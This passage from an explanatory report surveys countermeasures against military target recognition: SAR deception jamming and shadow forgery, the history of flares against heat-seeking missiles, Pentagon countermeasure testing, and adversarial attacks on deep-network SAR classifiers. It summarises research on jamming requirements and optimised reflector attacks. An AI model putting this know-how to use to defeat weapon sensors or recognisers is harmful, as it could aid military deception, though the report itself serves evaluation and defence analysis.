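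The jammer can respond by copying a slice of the current pulse and returning it while the rest is still arriving. Changing the waveform between pulses does nothing against this, so the radar also has to vary the signal within each pulse. But conventional processing of irregular pulses leaves stronger ripples, called sidelobes, around each bright object. In a SAR image these could hide a faint target or add spurious bright points to a vehicle's pattern. Calatrava and colleagues describe reconstruction methods that avoid much of the problem but need far more computation. They also describe codes that preserve coherence but may be regular enough for a jammer to predict. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) reports that combining waveform changes with a modified filter along the flight path suppresses false targets without losing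 sharpness in distance.

A radar system with several receivers can check whether an echo's path lengths fit a single position. An echo's delay gives only the total length of the path from transmitter to object to receiver. For a real vehicle, this length differs between receivers, but all the lengths fit one position, whereas a forged echo with a single fixed delay produces lengths that fit different positions. Zefi and colleagues simulated 18 false targets in this way with one radar and two extra receivers, and the targets appeared in different places in the three images. Real echoes also vary with the direction from which a receiver views the object, while the copies that a jammer sends to several receivers stay very similar, so comparing the echoes provides a second test.

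Adding receivers costs more to deploy and maintain, and it doesn't always defeat jamming. A jammer that knows where the receivers are can send each one a separate signal with its own delay. Calatrava and colleagues describe cooperating jammers that work out a radar network's layout and present consistent false targets to the whole network. One proposed defense is to add receivers that never transmit, which are harder for the jammer to locate.

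Shadows can expose a false target in a single image. A false echo adds brightness but doesn't darken the ground behind it, so it lacks the dark strip that a real vehicle leaves. Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow-Based False Target Identification for SAR Images*, argue that shadows now separate real targets from false ones better than texture, scale or shape, because forgeries have become so similar to real targets in those respects. The check weakens when the radar looks down steeply. At 60° below the horizontal, a vehicle 2.4 m high has a shadow only 1.4 m long, which is under five cells at 0.3 m resolution.

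To forge the shadow, a jammer would have to cancel the ground's echo in every cell of the strip with a signal of equal strength and opposite phase. Chiari and colleagues simulated cancellation on their point targets. With exact data on the satellite's position, the jammer removed one target entirely and cut another from 1,000 m² to 200 m². With position errors typical of public tracking data, 6 km along one axis and 100 m along the other two, the first target stayed visible at about 600 m² and the second at 430 m².

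### What the jammer's operator has to know

Placing a false target is easier than erasing a real one, but the jammer still needs to know where the radar is. Zefi and colleagues ran their jammer 1,000 times at each of nine levels of position error, from 0.3 m to 1 km. With an error of 0.3 m, the spread in the false targets' positions was 5.6 m for the single radar and 8.1 m for each extra receiver. Some false targets were meant to be only 5 m apart, so a group of them imitating a vehicle would keep its shape only if the errors moved all the points together. With errors of 500 m, false targets could fall outside the scene.

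A satellite's orbit is at least predictable, but an aircraft can change course, and its operators can change the waveform. Some proposals reduce the need for advance knowledge by using several linked receivers on the ground, which locate the radar by comparing the arrival times of its pulses. These designs still depend on locating the radar quickly and precisely enough to correct every pulse.

Researchers differ on how far deception of SAR has advanced. Calatrava and colleagues write that several studies have demonstrated it successfully, despite SAR's long coherent processing. Chiari and colleagues call the fully adapted jammer "a theoretical construct at the moment", because it would have to calculate its corrections as the pulses arrive. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a demonstration. Zefi and colleagues succeeded in simulation and left real-world tests to future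 work. Freiherr von Chiari (2025), in *Investigations of jamming-effects on SAR-systems and analyses of countermeasures*, also used simulation to assess protective measures.

Simulations leave out much that would hinder the jammer, such as imperfect antennas, delays in the electronics and an aircraft's unsteady flight, and some things that would help it, such as analysts who are short of time. The lack of published trials is weak evidence about what armed forces can do, because any study of countermeasures soon runs into classified information, as the Navy textbook notes.

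## How countermeasures were tested and answered

Heat-seeking missiles give the clearest public record of two sides adapting to each other's countermeasures, because armed forces have fired them in combat for more than sixty years. Their seekers, the sensors in the nose that steer the missile, have a simpler task than the recognisers described so far, because a pilot or soldier picks the target and the seeker only has to follow it. Early designs still relied on much the same assumption as the CFAR detector, that the target is the brightest thing in view.

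### Flares against simple seekers

The American Sidewinder missile entered service in 1956 with a detector sensitive to wavelengths around 2 micrometres, where only very hot metal stands out, so pilots had to fire it from behind the enemy aircraft, in view of the engine's tailpipe. A patterned disc spinning in front of the detector chopped the incoming light into pulses, and their timing indicated the direction of the heat source.

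This arrangement cannot separate two sources in the same field of view. The missile steers towards their centre of brightness,

$$\theta = \frac{I_a\theta_a + I_f\theta_f}{I_a+I_f},$$

where $I_a$ and $I_f$ are the brightness of the aircraft and the flare, and $\theta_a$ and $\theta_f$ their directions. Suppose a flare burns four times as brightly as the engine and has moved 60 m from the aircraft, measured across the line of sight, when the missile is 1.5 km away. The two sources are 2.3° apart, and the missile points 80% of the way to the flare, 1.8° from the aircraft. If the seeker sees only 1.75° to each side, the aircraft has left its view and the missile follows the flare alone.

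The Soviet Union built a close copy of the Sidewinder, and NATO called this copy the Atoll. In 1972 North Vietnamese forces also began firing the Soviet Strela-2, a shoulder-launched missile that homed on hot metal in the same way. American helicopter crews responded with flares and with ducts that turned the exhaust up into the rotor's airflow, where it cooled.

American testers could sometimes test flares against the enemy's own missiles. A once-secret report, now public, from the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, FTD (1974), describes airborne tests in Florida of a standard flare against real Atoll missiles and the American Falcon. The preface ties the flares' effectiveness to the test conditions. This caution matters because a flare's success depends on its timing, the distance and the direction of attack.

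### Seekers that check what they follow

Missile designers first changed the wavelength. A cooled detector can work at 3–5 micrometres, where cooler metal and exhaust gas are also visible. The radiation from a hot surface at wavelength $\lambda$ (in micrometres) and temperature $T$ (in kelvin) is proportional to

$$B(\lambda,T)=\frac{1}{\lambda^5\left(e^{14388/\lambda T}-1\right)}.$$

At a wavelength of 2 micrometres, a flare at 2,200 K is about 117 times as bright per unit area as a tailpipe at 900 K. At 4 micrometres it is only 13 times as bright, so it loses most of its advantage. The AIM-9L Sidewinder of the late 1970s had a cooled detector and could follow an aircraft from any direction, including head-on.

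Later designs added tests that a flare should fail:

- **Timing.** A flare four times as bright as the engine multiplies the seeker's signal by five in a fraction of a second. A seeker that detects such a jump can stop steering by brightness and continue its previous turn until the flare has left its view.
- **Motion.** A flare is light and slows sharply in the air, while the aircraft keeps its speed. A seeker can reject a source whose direction suddenly changes at a different rate.
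- **Colour.** The flare in the example is 5.2 times as bright at 2 micrometres as at 4, while the tailpipe is 0.58 times as bright. A seeker that measures both bands can tell them apart however bright either one is.

The AIM-9M Sidewinder brought better flare rejection in the early 1980s. In the same decade, two shoulder-launched missiles, the Soviet Igla and a new version of the American Stinger, compared signals in two wavelength bands to tell flares from aircraft. These checks have drawbacks, because lighting the afterburner makes the signal jump as a flare does, and a missile that responds by continuing its previous turn can lose an aircraft that changes course. If the aircraft starts a 6 g turn at the moment the missile does this, it will be 29 m from its predicted position after one second and 118 m after two.

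### The aircraft's side replies

Flare makers responded by changing the materials to bring the flare's colour closer to an engine's, and by building flares that fly forward for a while instead of dropping behind. Crews also stopped relying on one flare at a time and now release a programmed sequence, with spacing and a pattern that engineers choose to defeat particular seekers.

Choosing a flare sequence takes repeated trials against real seekers. In fiscal year 2016 the US Army compared sequences for five helicopter configurations at Seeker Bowl XI. The Center for Countermeasures, a Pentagon test unit, supplied eight infrared seekers and analysed the results quickly enough for the Army to adjust the timing during the test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that the Army then changed the sequence in service for every configuration except the CH-47F transport helicopter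 with its exhaust suppressor. It also reported that a later Seeker Bowl, in the autumn of 2017, led to a change for the CH-47F. Neither account gives the share of seekers that followed the flares, so the tests show that the old sequences could be improved but not by how much.

Early jammers were lamps that flashed at about the rate of the seeker's spinning disc, which corrupted the timing the seeker used to find the target's direction. Newer ones detect an approaching missile, turn a small turret towards it and shine a laser into its seeker. These have become important because seekers like that of the AIM-9X, which the United States fielded in 2003, form an image of the target and can use its shape as well as its brightness.

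A laser jammer needs its own recognition software to pick out a missile's plume among fires, factory chimneys and the aircraft's own flares. In 2016, DOT&E described tests of this ability. One checked whether a jammer could keep tracking a missile while flares burned nearby. Flares protect a helicopter from older seekers but can hinder the jammer used against newer ones. In another test, an Apache helicopter flew around Houston while a simulator among the city's buildings and industry imitated missile launches.

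| Period | How the seeker finds the aircraft | Main replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to mid-1970s | Centre of brightness near 2 micrometres | Bright flares, cooler exhausts, flashing lamps |
| Late 1970s | Centre of brightness at longer wavelengths, from any direction | Flares that emit more in the longer band |
| 1980s and 1990s | Checks on timing, motion and colour | Programmed sequences, better-matched or self-propelled flares |
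| From about 2000 | Image of the target's shape | Lasers aimed at the seeker |

The periods overlap widely, since armies keep old missiles for decades and a crew may not know which kind it faces.

Published effectiveness figures are few and poor. The best-known concern Afghanistan, where the United States began supplying Stinger missiles to fighters opposing Soviet forces in 1986. A US Army estimate credited the fighters with shooting down 269 aircraft in about 340 shots, or 79%. It relied on the fighters' own reports, and Soviet figures for aircraft lost to all causes in 1987 and 1988 are less than half as high. Soviet crews adapted by releasing flares, flying higher and operating more at night. Even an accurate kill rate would not show how much the flares helped, because crews changed several things at once.

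### The Center for Countermeasures

The Pentagon set up the Center for Countermeasures in 1972, when weapons that guide themselves in their final moments were spreading quickly. It is based at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*, the Center's chapter in the annual report for fiscal year 2024, it tests both countermeasures and the means of overcoming them for all the US armed services, and it moved to DOT&E in 1999 from a Pentagon engineering office. Its main asset is portable equipment that imitates a threat, such as a trailer that reproduces the infrared and ultraviolet glow of a missile launch.

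The Center reported 32 activities in fiscal year 2016, 43 in 2018, 32 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Aircraft protection accounted for 20 of the 32 activities in 2024. Aircraft and ground vehicle protection together accounted for more than 25 of the 49 in 2025, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Other activities involved laser weapons, drone defence and training exercises. The totals are only a rough guide to effort, since a day of pilot training and a three-month flight trial can each count as one activity.

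Tests of camouflage against weapons that find their own aim point are rarer. In 2016 the Center put nets and infrared smoke around a stationary target while the US Navy fired a JSOW C-1, a glide weapon that homes with an infrared camera. The Navy had just modified the weapon to attack moving ships and wanted to know whether it could still hit a concealed target on land. The Center wrote an independent assessment, but the public summary does not include the result. That year the Center also helped put battlefield smoke in front of the guidance section of a new air-to-ground missile, partly to check that simulations of the missile's flight matched what the sensors recorded.

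One item in the 2025 report is closer to current military AI. At a drone competition, the Center set out inflatable decoys as targets for teams practising real-time visual search and identification. DOT&E does not report how many teams mistook a decoy for a real vehicle, or how much of the identification was done by software.

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. An outside laser can swamp the receiver or add false returns, much as a jammer does to a radar. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the Center identified a way to imitate an enemy's use of lasers against the lidar of an autonomous Army transport vehicle in upcoming tests. This is evidence that the Pentagon takes the threat seriously enough to test for it, but not yet that the vehicle fails.

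TETRA is a joint office of DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency, founded in 2000. It checks how closely the missiles, radars and computer models that stand in for enemy equipment resemble the originals. In 2025 it finished validating 10 radio-frequency and 10 infrared or optical threat models, and it is developing models of electronic warfare systems that use AI to change their behaviour. These adaptive models matter because a surrogate that always behaves the same way can't show how a system copes with an opponent that learns.

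### Joint camouflage trials

In the 1995 Joint Camouflage, Concealment and Deception test, aircrews attacked camouflaged targets. The test could have been the best evidence on camouflage against aircrews, but only the Army manual's short summary of the results appears to be public.

The camouflage test belonged to a Pentagon programme for testing the services together. *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered 13 of the programme's tests completed between 1972 and 1981, three of them in depth, and found that the programme gave few credible answers. It listed plans that left out critical issues and designs that set up unrealistic conditions among the main causes. The review predates the camouflage test, so it does not show that the same faults recurred, but it is a reason to see the test's design and data before relying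 on a one-line result.

### The 2005 call for certification

Dougherty's study for the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board concluded that no single sensor was robust enough to detect all classes of target through camouflage and deception. This was a judgement based on nine days of briefings from developers, users and research agencies. The published list of conditions covered by the outside evaluators' data does not mention nets, decoys or jamming, and the study's chart of performance under countermeasures contains no measured values.

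The panel suggested ways to answer countermeasures. A low-resolution sensor covering a wide area could pass locations to a higher-resolution one, which needs little communication because only the position is sent. Several kinds of sensor could examine the same object, but Dougherty noted that nobody had yet quantified the benefit. Analysts could also compare a new image with an earlier one of the same place, which can reveal a vehicle that has since arrived, even under a net that hides its type. This change detection needs an earlier image taken in a suitable way, and it also picks up ordinary traffic and newly placed decoys.

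The panel also proposed that the Air Force set up an independent activity to characterise and certify ATR systems before buying them, whether they worked alone or assisted a person. The panel modelled this on the Central Inertial Guidance Test Facility at Holloman Air Force Base, which tested all developers' navigation equipment by common criteria. It wanted independent testing because "it is natural for system developers to be overly enthusiastic" about their products. It also found that most ATR testing did not check whether a system could reject civilian and allied vehicles.

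Dougherty worked for the defence contractor Raytheon, and three of the panel's government advisers came from the Air Force laboratory that led ATR research, whose work the study praised highly. These ties gave them some reason to play down the need for outside checks, which makes their support for certification more convincing.

Two decades later, the most publicly visible independent check is DOT&E's evaluation of whole weapons. The office issued 28 system evaluations in fiscal year 2025, on systems from rifles to air operations centre software, but none was for a target recogniser on its own. A weapon can pass such an evaluation without anyone publishing how its recogniser handles decoys or civilian lorries. The Air Force may certify recognisers internally, but the Center's annual reports describe support for particular tests, not a certificate that a buyer must obtain.

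DOT&E has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced its staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposes the cuts, reported that the number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 251 to 152. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress needs to require oversight explicitly for rapid prototyping and classified programmes. New autonomous systems often begin in such programmes.

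### Grading the evidence

Evidence about countermeasures comes from five kinds of setting. Realism generally increases down the table, but the quality of measurement falls.

| Setting | What testers can measure | What may differ from war |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Everything, over thousands of cases | Any effect that the model leaves out |
| Laboratory test | The response of real hardware to known signals | Distance, weather, terrain and movement |
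| Instrumented field trial | Real sensors and targets at recorded positions | Few vehicles and sites; the tester picks the countermeasure |
| Exercise | Decisions by crews under some pressure | Safety limits, known terrain, incomplete records |
| Combat | What wrecks, videos and witnesses reveal | Nothing, but the true number of targets is often unknown |

A simulation can be better evidence than a badly recorded battle if someone has checked the model against measurements. DOT&E considers simulation necessary because live tests cannot cover every combat situation, but it insists on independent validation. In its report on missile defence, it repeated an earlier recommendation that models adequately represent electronic attack and other countermeasures.

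How far a result applies to ATR also depends on whether the countermeasure worked against a person, a simple seeker or a recognition algorithm, since a dummy that fails to convince an analyst may still match a template. Whether either side could change its methods after seeing the other's matters too. So does who ran or paid for the test, because a developer gains from good results and an armed service may want to justify a purchase.

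| Result | Setting | Who or what faced the countermeasure | Did either side adapt? | Who ran or paid for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar nets left 70% of vehicles detected | Field trial | ATR algorithm | No | Lincoln Laboratory, which built the system |
| Software recognised vehicles with 70% of their bright points replaced | Simulation on real images | ATR algorithm | No | The software's developers |
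| Algorithms declared half of non-target vehicles to be targets | Field data | ATR algorithms | No, the vehicles were ordinary confusers | Outside evaluators |
| Extra camouflage cut acquisitions of a parked tank from 30 to 8 in 38 trials | Field trial | People | No | US Army |
| Chip design produced an image like a real ship's | Simulation | Only the designers' own comparison | No | Naval Postgraduate School |
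| New flare sequences replaced old ones | Field trial | Missile seekers | Yes, the flares | US Army |
| Camouflage and decoys reduced attacks on the correct target | Field trial with aircrews | People | Not reported | US armed services |
| Few wrecks remained after air strikes in Kosovo | Combat | Mostly people | Yes | Rival counts by the two sides and the press |

No row in the table combines a reliably measured effect on an ATR algorithm with an opponent who adapted. The flare record comes closest. It shows that a fixed countermeasure loses value once the other side studies it, as does a fixed recogniser. It does not show how quickly a radar recogniser would lose accuracy, because following one chosen aircraft is a different problem from searching a landscape.

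Small samples add to the uncertainty. If flares defeat a seeker in all 20 shots of a trial, the flares' true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Reusing the same objects makes the problem worse. Lincoln Laboratory's 162 images of camouflaged vehicles showed only a few vehicles from many angles, so they are weaker evidence about other vehicles and nets than 162 independent samples would be. For one laser jammer, by contrast, DOT&E reported in 2018 that the Center had generated 24,150 simulated missile signatures. That many trials can reveal rare failures if the simulated plumes resemble real ones.

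### What the record leaves out

Many of the most useful results are classified. DOT&E's 2025 report, for example, puts its assessment of upgrades to the Tomahawk cruise missile's control and planning systems in a classified document. Published results may therefore be a biased sample, but the direction of the bias is hard to guess because armed forces have reason to hide both countermeasures that work well and weapons that are easily deceived.

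Public access narrowed further on 30 July 2026, when DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them. In August, POGO found that many of the files still opened at their old addresses and copied them to its own site. It argues that the removal breaks laws requiring publication. The official's concern about AI is plausible, since software can now assemble scattered details from thousands of pages, but the same details help outsiders check whether a weapon works.

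Few published tests set a recogniser against an opponent who adapts. Keeping the same net or turret position throughout a trial makes the results repeatable, but a more demanding trial would let one team see the recogniser's errors, change the countermeasure and try again, then let the developers change the recogniser and retest it. The Seeker Bowls did the first half of this for flares. Current Pentagon guidance on testing AI calls for adversarial testing, but there is little of it in the older ATR record.

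Test sets have often been close to the training data, as in the standard MSTAR test, where the viewing angles of the training and test images differ by only 2°. Heat-seeking missiles had a similar problem. John Manclark, who commanded the secret US squadron that flew Soviet-built fighters in the 1980s, recalled that the AIM-9P Sidewinder ignored American flares but followed Soviet ones. Its designers had tuned it to reject American flares, and Soviet flares differed in burn time, brightness and how they separated from the aircraft. Testers found the fault only when they obtained Soviet flares, which is why the Pentagon still sends teams abroad to record live missile firings, as it did in Sweden in 2018 and 2024.

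## Weaknesses that deep networks added

Most recognisers before deep learning relied on measurements that an engineer had chosen. Lincoln Laboratory's discriminator, for example, measured how strongly an object's power was concentrated in a few bright points. A deep network starts from the pixels and passes them through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. A training program adjusts the weights until the network labels most training images correctly, without anyone choosing which properties of the image the weights end up measuring.

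Learned features usually give higher accuracy than designed ones, but they also give an opponent new openings. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate which change to an image will do the most harm. The network may respond to features of the test site as well as the vehicle. Whoever supplies the training data or a pretrained network can influence how the final network behaves. A standard classifier assigns every object to one of its training classes, even when the object belongs to none of them.

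### Many tiny changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by optimisation against a model, to make the model give a wrong output. In an early case, faint noise changed a network's label for a photograph from "school bus" to "ostrich". *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reproduces this case.

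The attack reuses the mathematics of training. A training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient for each pixel, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors published in 2014, does this in one step:

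$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f$ the network, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, and $\varepsilon$ the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel's gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$.

A linear recogniser shows why changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose it computes a score $s = \sum w_i x_i$ over the 7,744 pixels of an 88 × 88 image and declares a tank when the score is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a tank scores 1.0. The attacker changes each pixel by 4/255, about 1.6% of the brightness range, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by 0.00016, but all 7,744 together lower it by 1.2, so the tank now scores −0.2 and the recogniser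 misses it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.014. The calculated changes move it 88 times as far, and this ratio grows with the size of the image because it is the square root of the number of pixels.

Template matching is less exposed to this. A matcher prefers a wrong template $B$ to the right template $A$ only if

$$\sum_i (R_i - B_i)^2 < \sum_i (R_i - A_i)^2,$$

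which means that the altered image $R$ really has become more like $B$ than like $A$. If the image starts as an exact copy of $A$ and the two templates differ by 0.2 at every pixel, a uniform change has to exceed 0.1 per pixel, which is six times the change in the linear example. Standard training gives a network no such margin. It rewards the network for putting the training images on the right side of each boundary, but a boundary can still pass very close to an image. The older trials tested nets, decoys and turned turrets, all of which change the image a great deal, and so they gave no warning of this weakness.

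Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, measured the effect on radar images. They trained eight networks on MSTAR and selected 1,000 test images that all eight classified correctly. With each pixel allowed to change by less than one of 255 grey levels, the fast gradient sign method fooled the networks on 32% of images on average, and a version that takes 20 smaller steps fooled them on 42%. The 20-step version fooled MobileNetV2, a compact network for ordinary photographs, on every image, but AConvNet, a small network designed for radar, on only 2.3%. MobileNetV2 takes larger input images, which may explain part of the difference but not all of it, because the attack fooled VGG11, which takes equally large images, on just 6%.

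Such fine changes are also fragile. A smoothing filter cut the 20-step attack's average from 42% to under 6%. The attacker also has to get the changes into the image, and RAND considers it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. Altering every pixel therefore matters mainly when the attacker can reach the image files, and an attacker with that access has simpler options. Smith and Ingram note that ordinary cyberattacks on the computers around a model are often more practical than calculating gradients.

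### Patches and reflectors

Attackers of camera systems get around the sensor problem with an adversarial patch, which changes only a small area but can be as conspicuous as necessary. They optimise the patch to work across many images or views. The usual example is a printed sticker on a road sign. Ink has almost no effect on radar, so an attack on a SAR recogniser needs objects that reflect or absorb radio waves.

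Peng and colleagues took a step in that direction with their Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack, which adds one to three scattering centres to an image. The attack uses gradients to adjust each centre's position, strength and length instead of thousands of pixels, and a standard radar model predicts how the centre would appear. One added centre fooled the eight networks on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. A median filter almost eliminated the pixel-by-pixel attacks, but the one-centre attack still worked on 40% of images.

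The program calculated each set of scatterers for one image, and so for one viewing angle. A crew with real reflectors would have to choose their positions before knowing where the radar would fly. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, raised a further objection, that the program could put scatterers in the vehicle's shadow, where no radar energy arrives for an object to reflect. They designed their own attack to work from unknown angles by choosing the reflector arrangement $\Theta$ that gives the highest average loss over $N$ views:

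$$\max_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(O_n(S) + O_n(\Theta)),\, y\big)$$

$O_n(S)$ is the image of the vehicle from view $n$, and $O_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same view. An arrangement that works moderately well from most directions scores higher than one that works perfectly from only one. Lemeire and colleagues searched for arrangements with a genetic algorithm, which varies and combines candidates and keeps the better ones.

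In a simulation, four optimised reflectors made AConvNet misclassify 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly without them. Four reflectors at random positions, still facing four different quarters of the compass, made it misclassify only 7.4%. Three optimised reflectors reached 40.7% and eight reached 82.2%.

The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% is the most useful result for comparing the old evidence with the new. Corner reflectors are among the oldest radar decoys, and earlier testers knew that extra bright points make recognition harder. But Jones and Bhanu scattered the false bright points at random when they simulated trees in front of a vehicle. A similar test of AConvNet would have understated its worst case about ninefold. Their voting method might also have done worse against points an opponent had chosen, but they did not test that.

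The 69.1% figure depends on favourable assumptions. The attacker knows the radar's technical specification and has full use of the network, and the evaluation includes images from the network's own training set. The simulation adds the reflector's image to the vehicle's, which leaves out echoes that bounce between the two. The reflector's brightness is also uncertain because MSTAR images have no absolute scale. Lemeire and colleagues set the peak of a 30 cm reflector to half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. A real one might be much brighter, because the usual formula gives a reflector of that size with square plates a peak cross-section of about 300 m², whereas the earlier clutter calculation used 10 m² for the whole vehicle. Peng and colleagues found that their attack weakened when the scatterer was too strong or too weak.

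### Attacking without the target network

An army would keep its network secret, so an opponent usually has to attack it without access. The standard approach is to train a substitute network on similar data, optimise the attack against the substitute, and rely on the same change to fool the real network. Researchers call this transfer. It plausibly works because networks trained on similar images for the same task often depend on similar properties.

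Attacks are much less reliable against a network other than the one they were optimised against. Peng and colleagues' three-scatterer attack fooled the network under test on 87.2% of images when they optimised it against that network, but on only 25.7% on average when they optimised it against a different one. The fast gradient sign method transferred on only about 1% of images. Lemeire and colleagues' reflectors transferred better. An arrangement optimised against AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older network for photographs, on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than against AConvNet. Arrangements optimised against other networks lost more of their effect when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

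All these substitutes learned from the same MSTAR images as their targets. A real opponent would have to collect or simulate its own images, and Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in data may reduce transfer. The published transfer rates are therefore probably higher than an opponent could expect against an unknown military network.

A defender can include attacked images in the training set, which is called adversarial training. Peng and colleagues did this for AConvNet with a weakened version of their scatterer attack. Accuracy against three scatterers rose from 8% to 46%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one point. The protection did not carry over to other attacks:

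| Training of AConvNet | Accuracy under three scatterers | Accuracy under small changes to every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 41.9% |
| With added scatterers | 46.3% | 13.4% |
| With small pixel changes | 10.9% | 86.5% |

Training the network against scatterers helped it resist the examples its developers had, but made it more vulnerable to pixel changes. Similarly, the AIM-9P Sidewinder could reject the flares its developers had, but Soviet flares defeated it.

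### Image files and real radars

Lemeire and colleagues reported in late 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. Papers often call reflector attacks "physical" because an attacker could in principle build the reflectors, but they evaluate the attacks in simulations that start from recorded images.

In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warp a radar image by moving nine control points. The limits on this movement are tight at the centre of the image, where the vehicle is, and looser around it. The attack fooled eight networks on an average of 78.6% of MSTAR images. Against a ResNet, it still succeeded on 63% of images after adversarial training, and on about 79% when the defence added random noise or compressed the image. Zhang and colleagues describe the distortion as difficult to produce with real hardware, and suggest deception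 jamming as a possible method.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attack the detection stage by weakening part of the image instead of adding to it. They argue that a jammer could produce this effect. However, weakening an echo requires a precise opposing signal, and the jammer that Chiari and colleagues simulated could not produce one from public tracking data.

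Researchers have attacked real radars of a simpler kind, the short-range ones that help cars avoid collisions. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys these attacks. In real-world tests of one attack, researchers used off-the-shelf equipment to make a radar detect false objects and miss real ones. A system called MadRadar estimates an unknown radar's settings while the radar operates, then adds, removes or shifts the objects it detects. The survey also describes a method that worked in the laboratory but had not been verified in changing road conditions.

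| Attack | What the attacker changed | Reported effect | Role of a real radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, Peng and colleagues | Pixel values | 32% of images fooled | Recorded the original images |
| Three scatterers, Peng and colleagues | Calculated bright points | 87% | Recorded the original images |
| Four reflectors, Lemeire and colleagues | Simulated objects and echoes | 69% | Recorded the original images |
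| Image warping, Zhang and colleagues | Shape of the image | 79% | Recorded the original images |
| Car radar attacks, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* | Radio signals | False objects added, real ones removed | Received the attack |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks and the limits on each attack differed. The car radar attacks are much stronger evidence of feasibility, but they deceive the part of the radar that detects objects and measures their distance and speed. They do not show that an opponent could make a SAR network label one vehicle as another.

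### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

A network can also learn the wrong thing without an attacker. A well-known example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. MSTAR has a similar fault. Its backgrounds are all flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of the vegetation also affect the echo. The standard test images show nearly the same ground as the training images, so the ground helps to identify the vehicle.

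Before deep learning reached the field, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) reported that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. According to Shaya, they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. MSTAR nevertheless remained the standard benchmark for another two decades.

Later experiments measured the effect in two ways. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images, which tests what the trained network depends on. Shaya blacked out the same parts in both the training and test images, which tests how much information each part contains.

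| Visible part of the MSTAR image | Network trained on whole images (Belloni and colleagues) | Network trained on that part only (Shaya) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 99.1% |
| Vehicle and shadow, no clutter | 33% | Not tested |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 98.5% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 73.3% |

Guessing among the ten vehicle types would score 10%. Shaya's figure of 73.3% comes from a frame only 16 pixels wide at the edge of each image, and his "vehicle only" image was a square that also included some of the surrounding ground. The 98.5% in the vehicle row shows that the vehicle provides nearly all the information needed, but a network trained on whole images also learned to depend on the surroundings and failed without them. The blacked-out areas probably exaggerate the failure, because the training images had no large black patches.

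How much a network relies on clutter varies greatly between vehicle types. Belloni and colleagues' network recognised the BTR-70 personnel carrier in every complete image, in 5% of images with the clutter removed and in 70% of images showing only clutter. It recognised the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun in 99% of images showing the vehicle alone. Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 work Shaya reviews, found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

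Swapping the background is closer to what happens in war, when the same vehicle appears in a different field. Geng and colleagues found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they replaced the clutter in the test images. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that recognition improves greatly with one proposed remedy, training on the vehicle alone. Shaya found no gain from this on the standard MSTAR test, where the familiar background helps and training on whole images already gives 99.1% accuracy.

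Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members, to work out how much each region contributes. The "team" consists of three image regions, the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. The contribution of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

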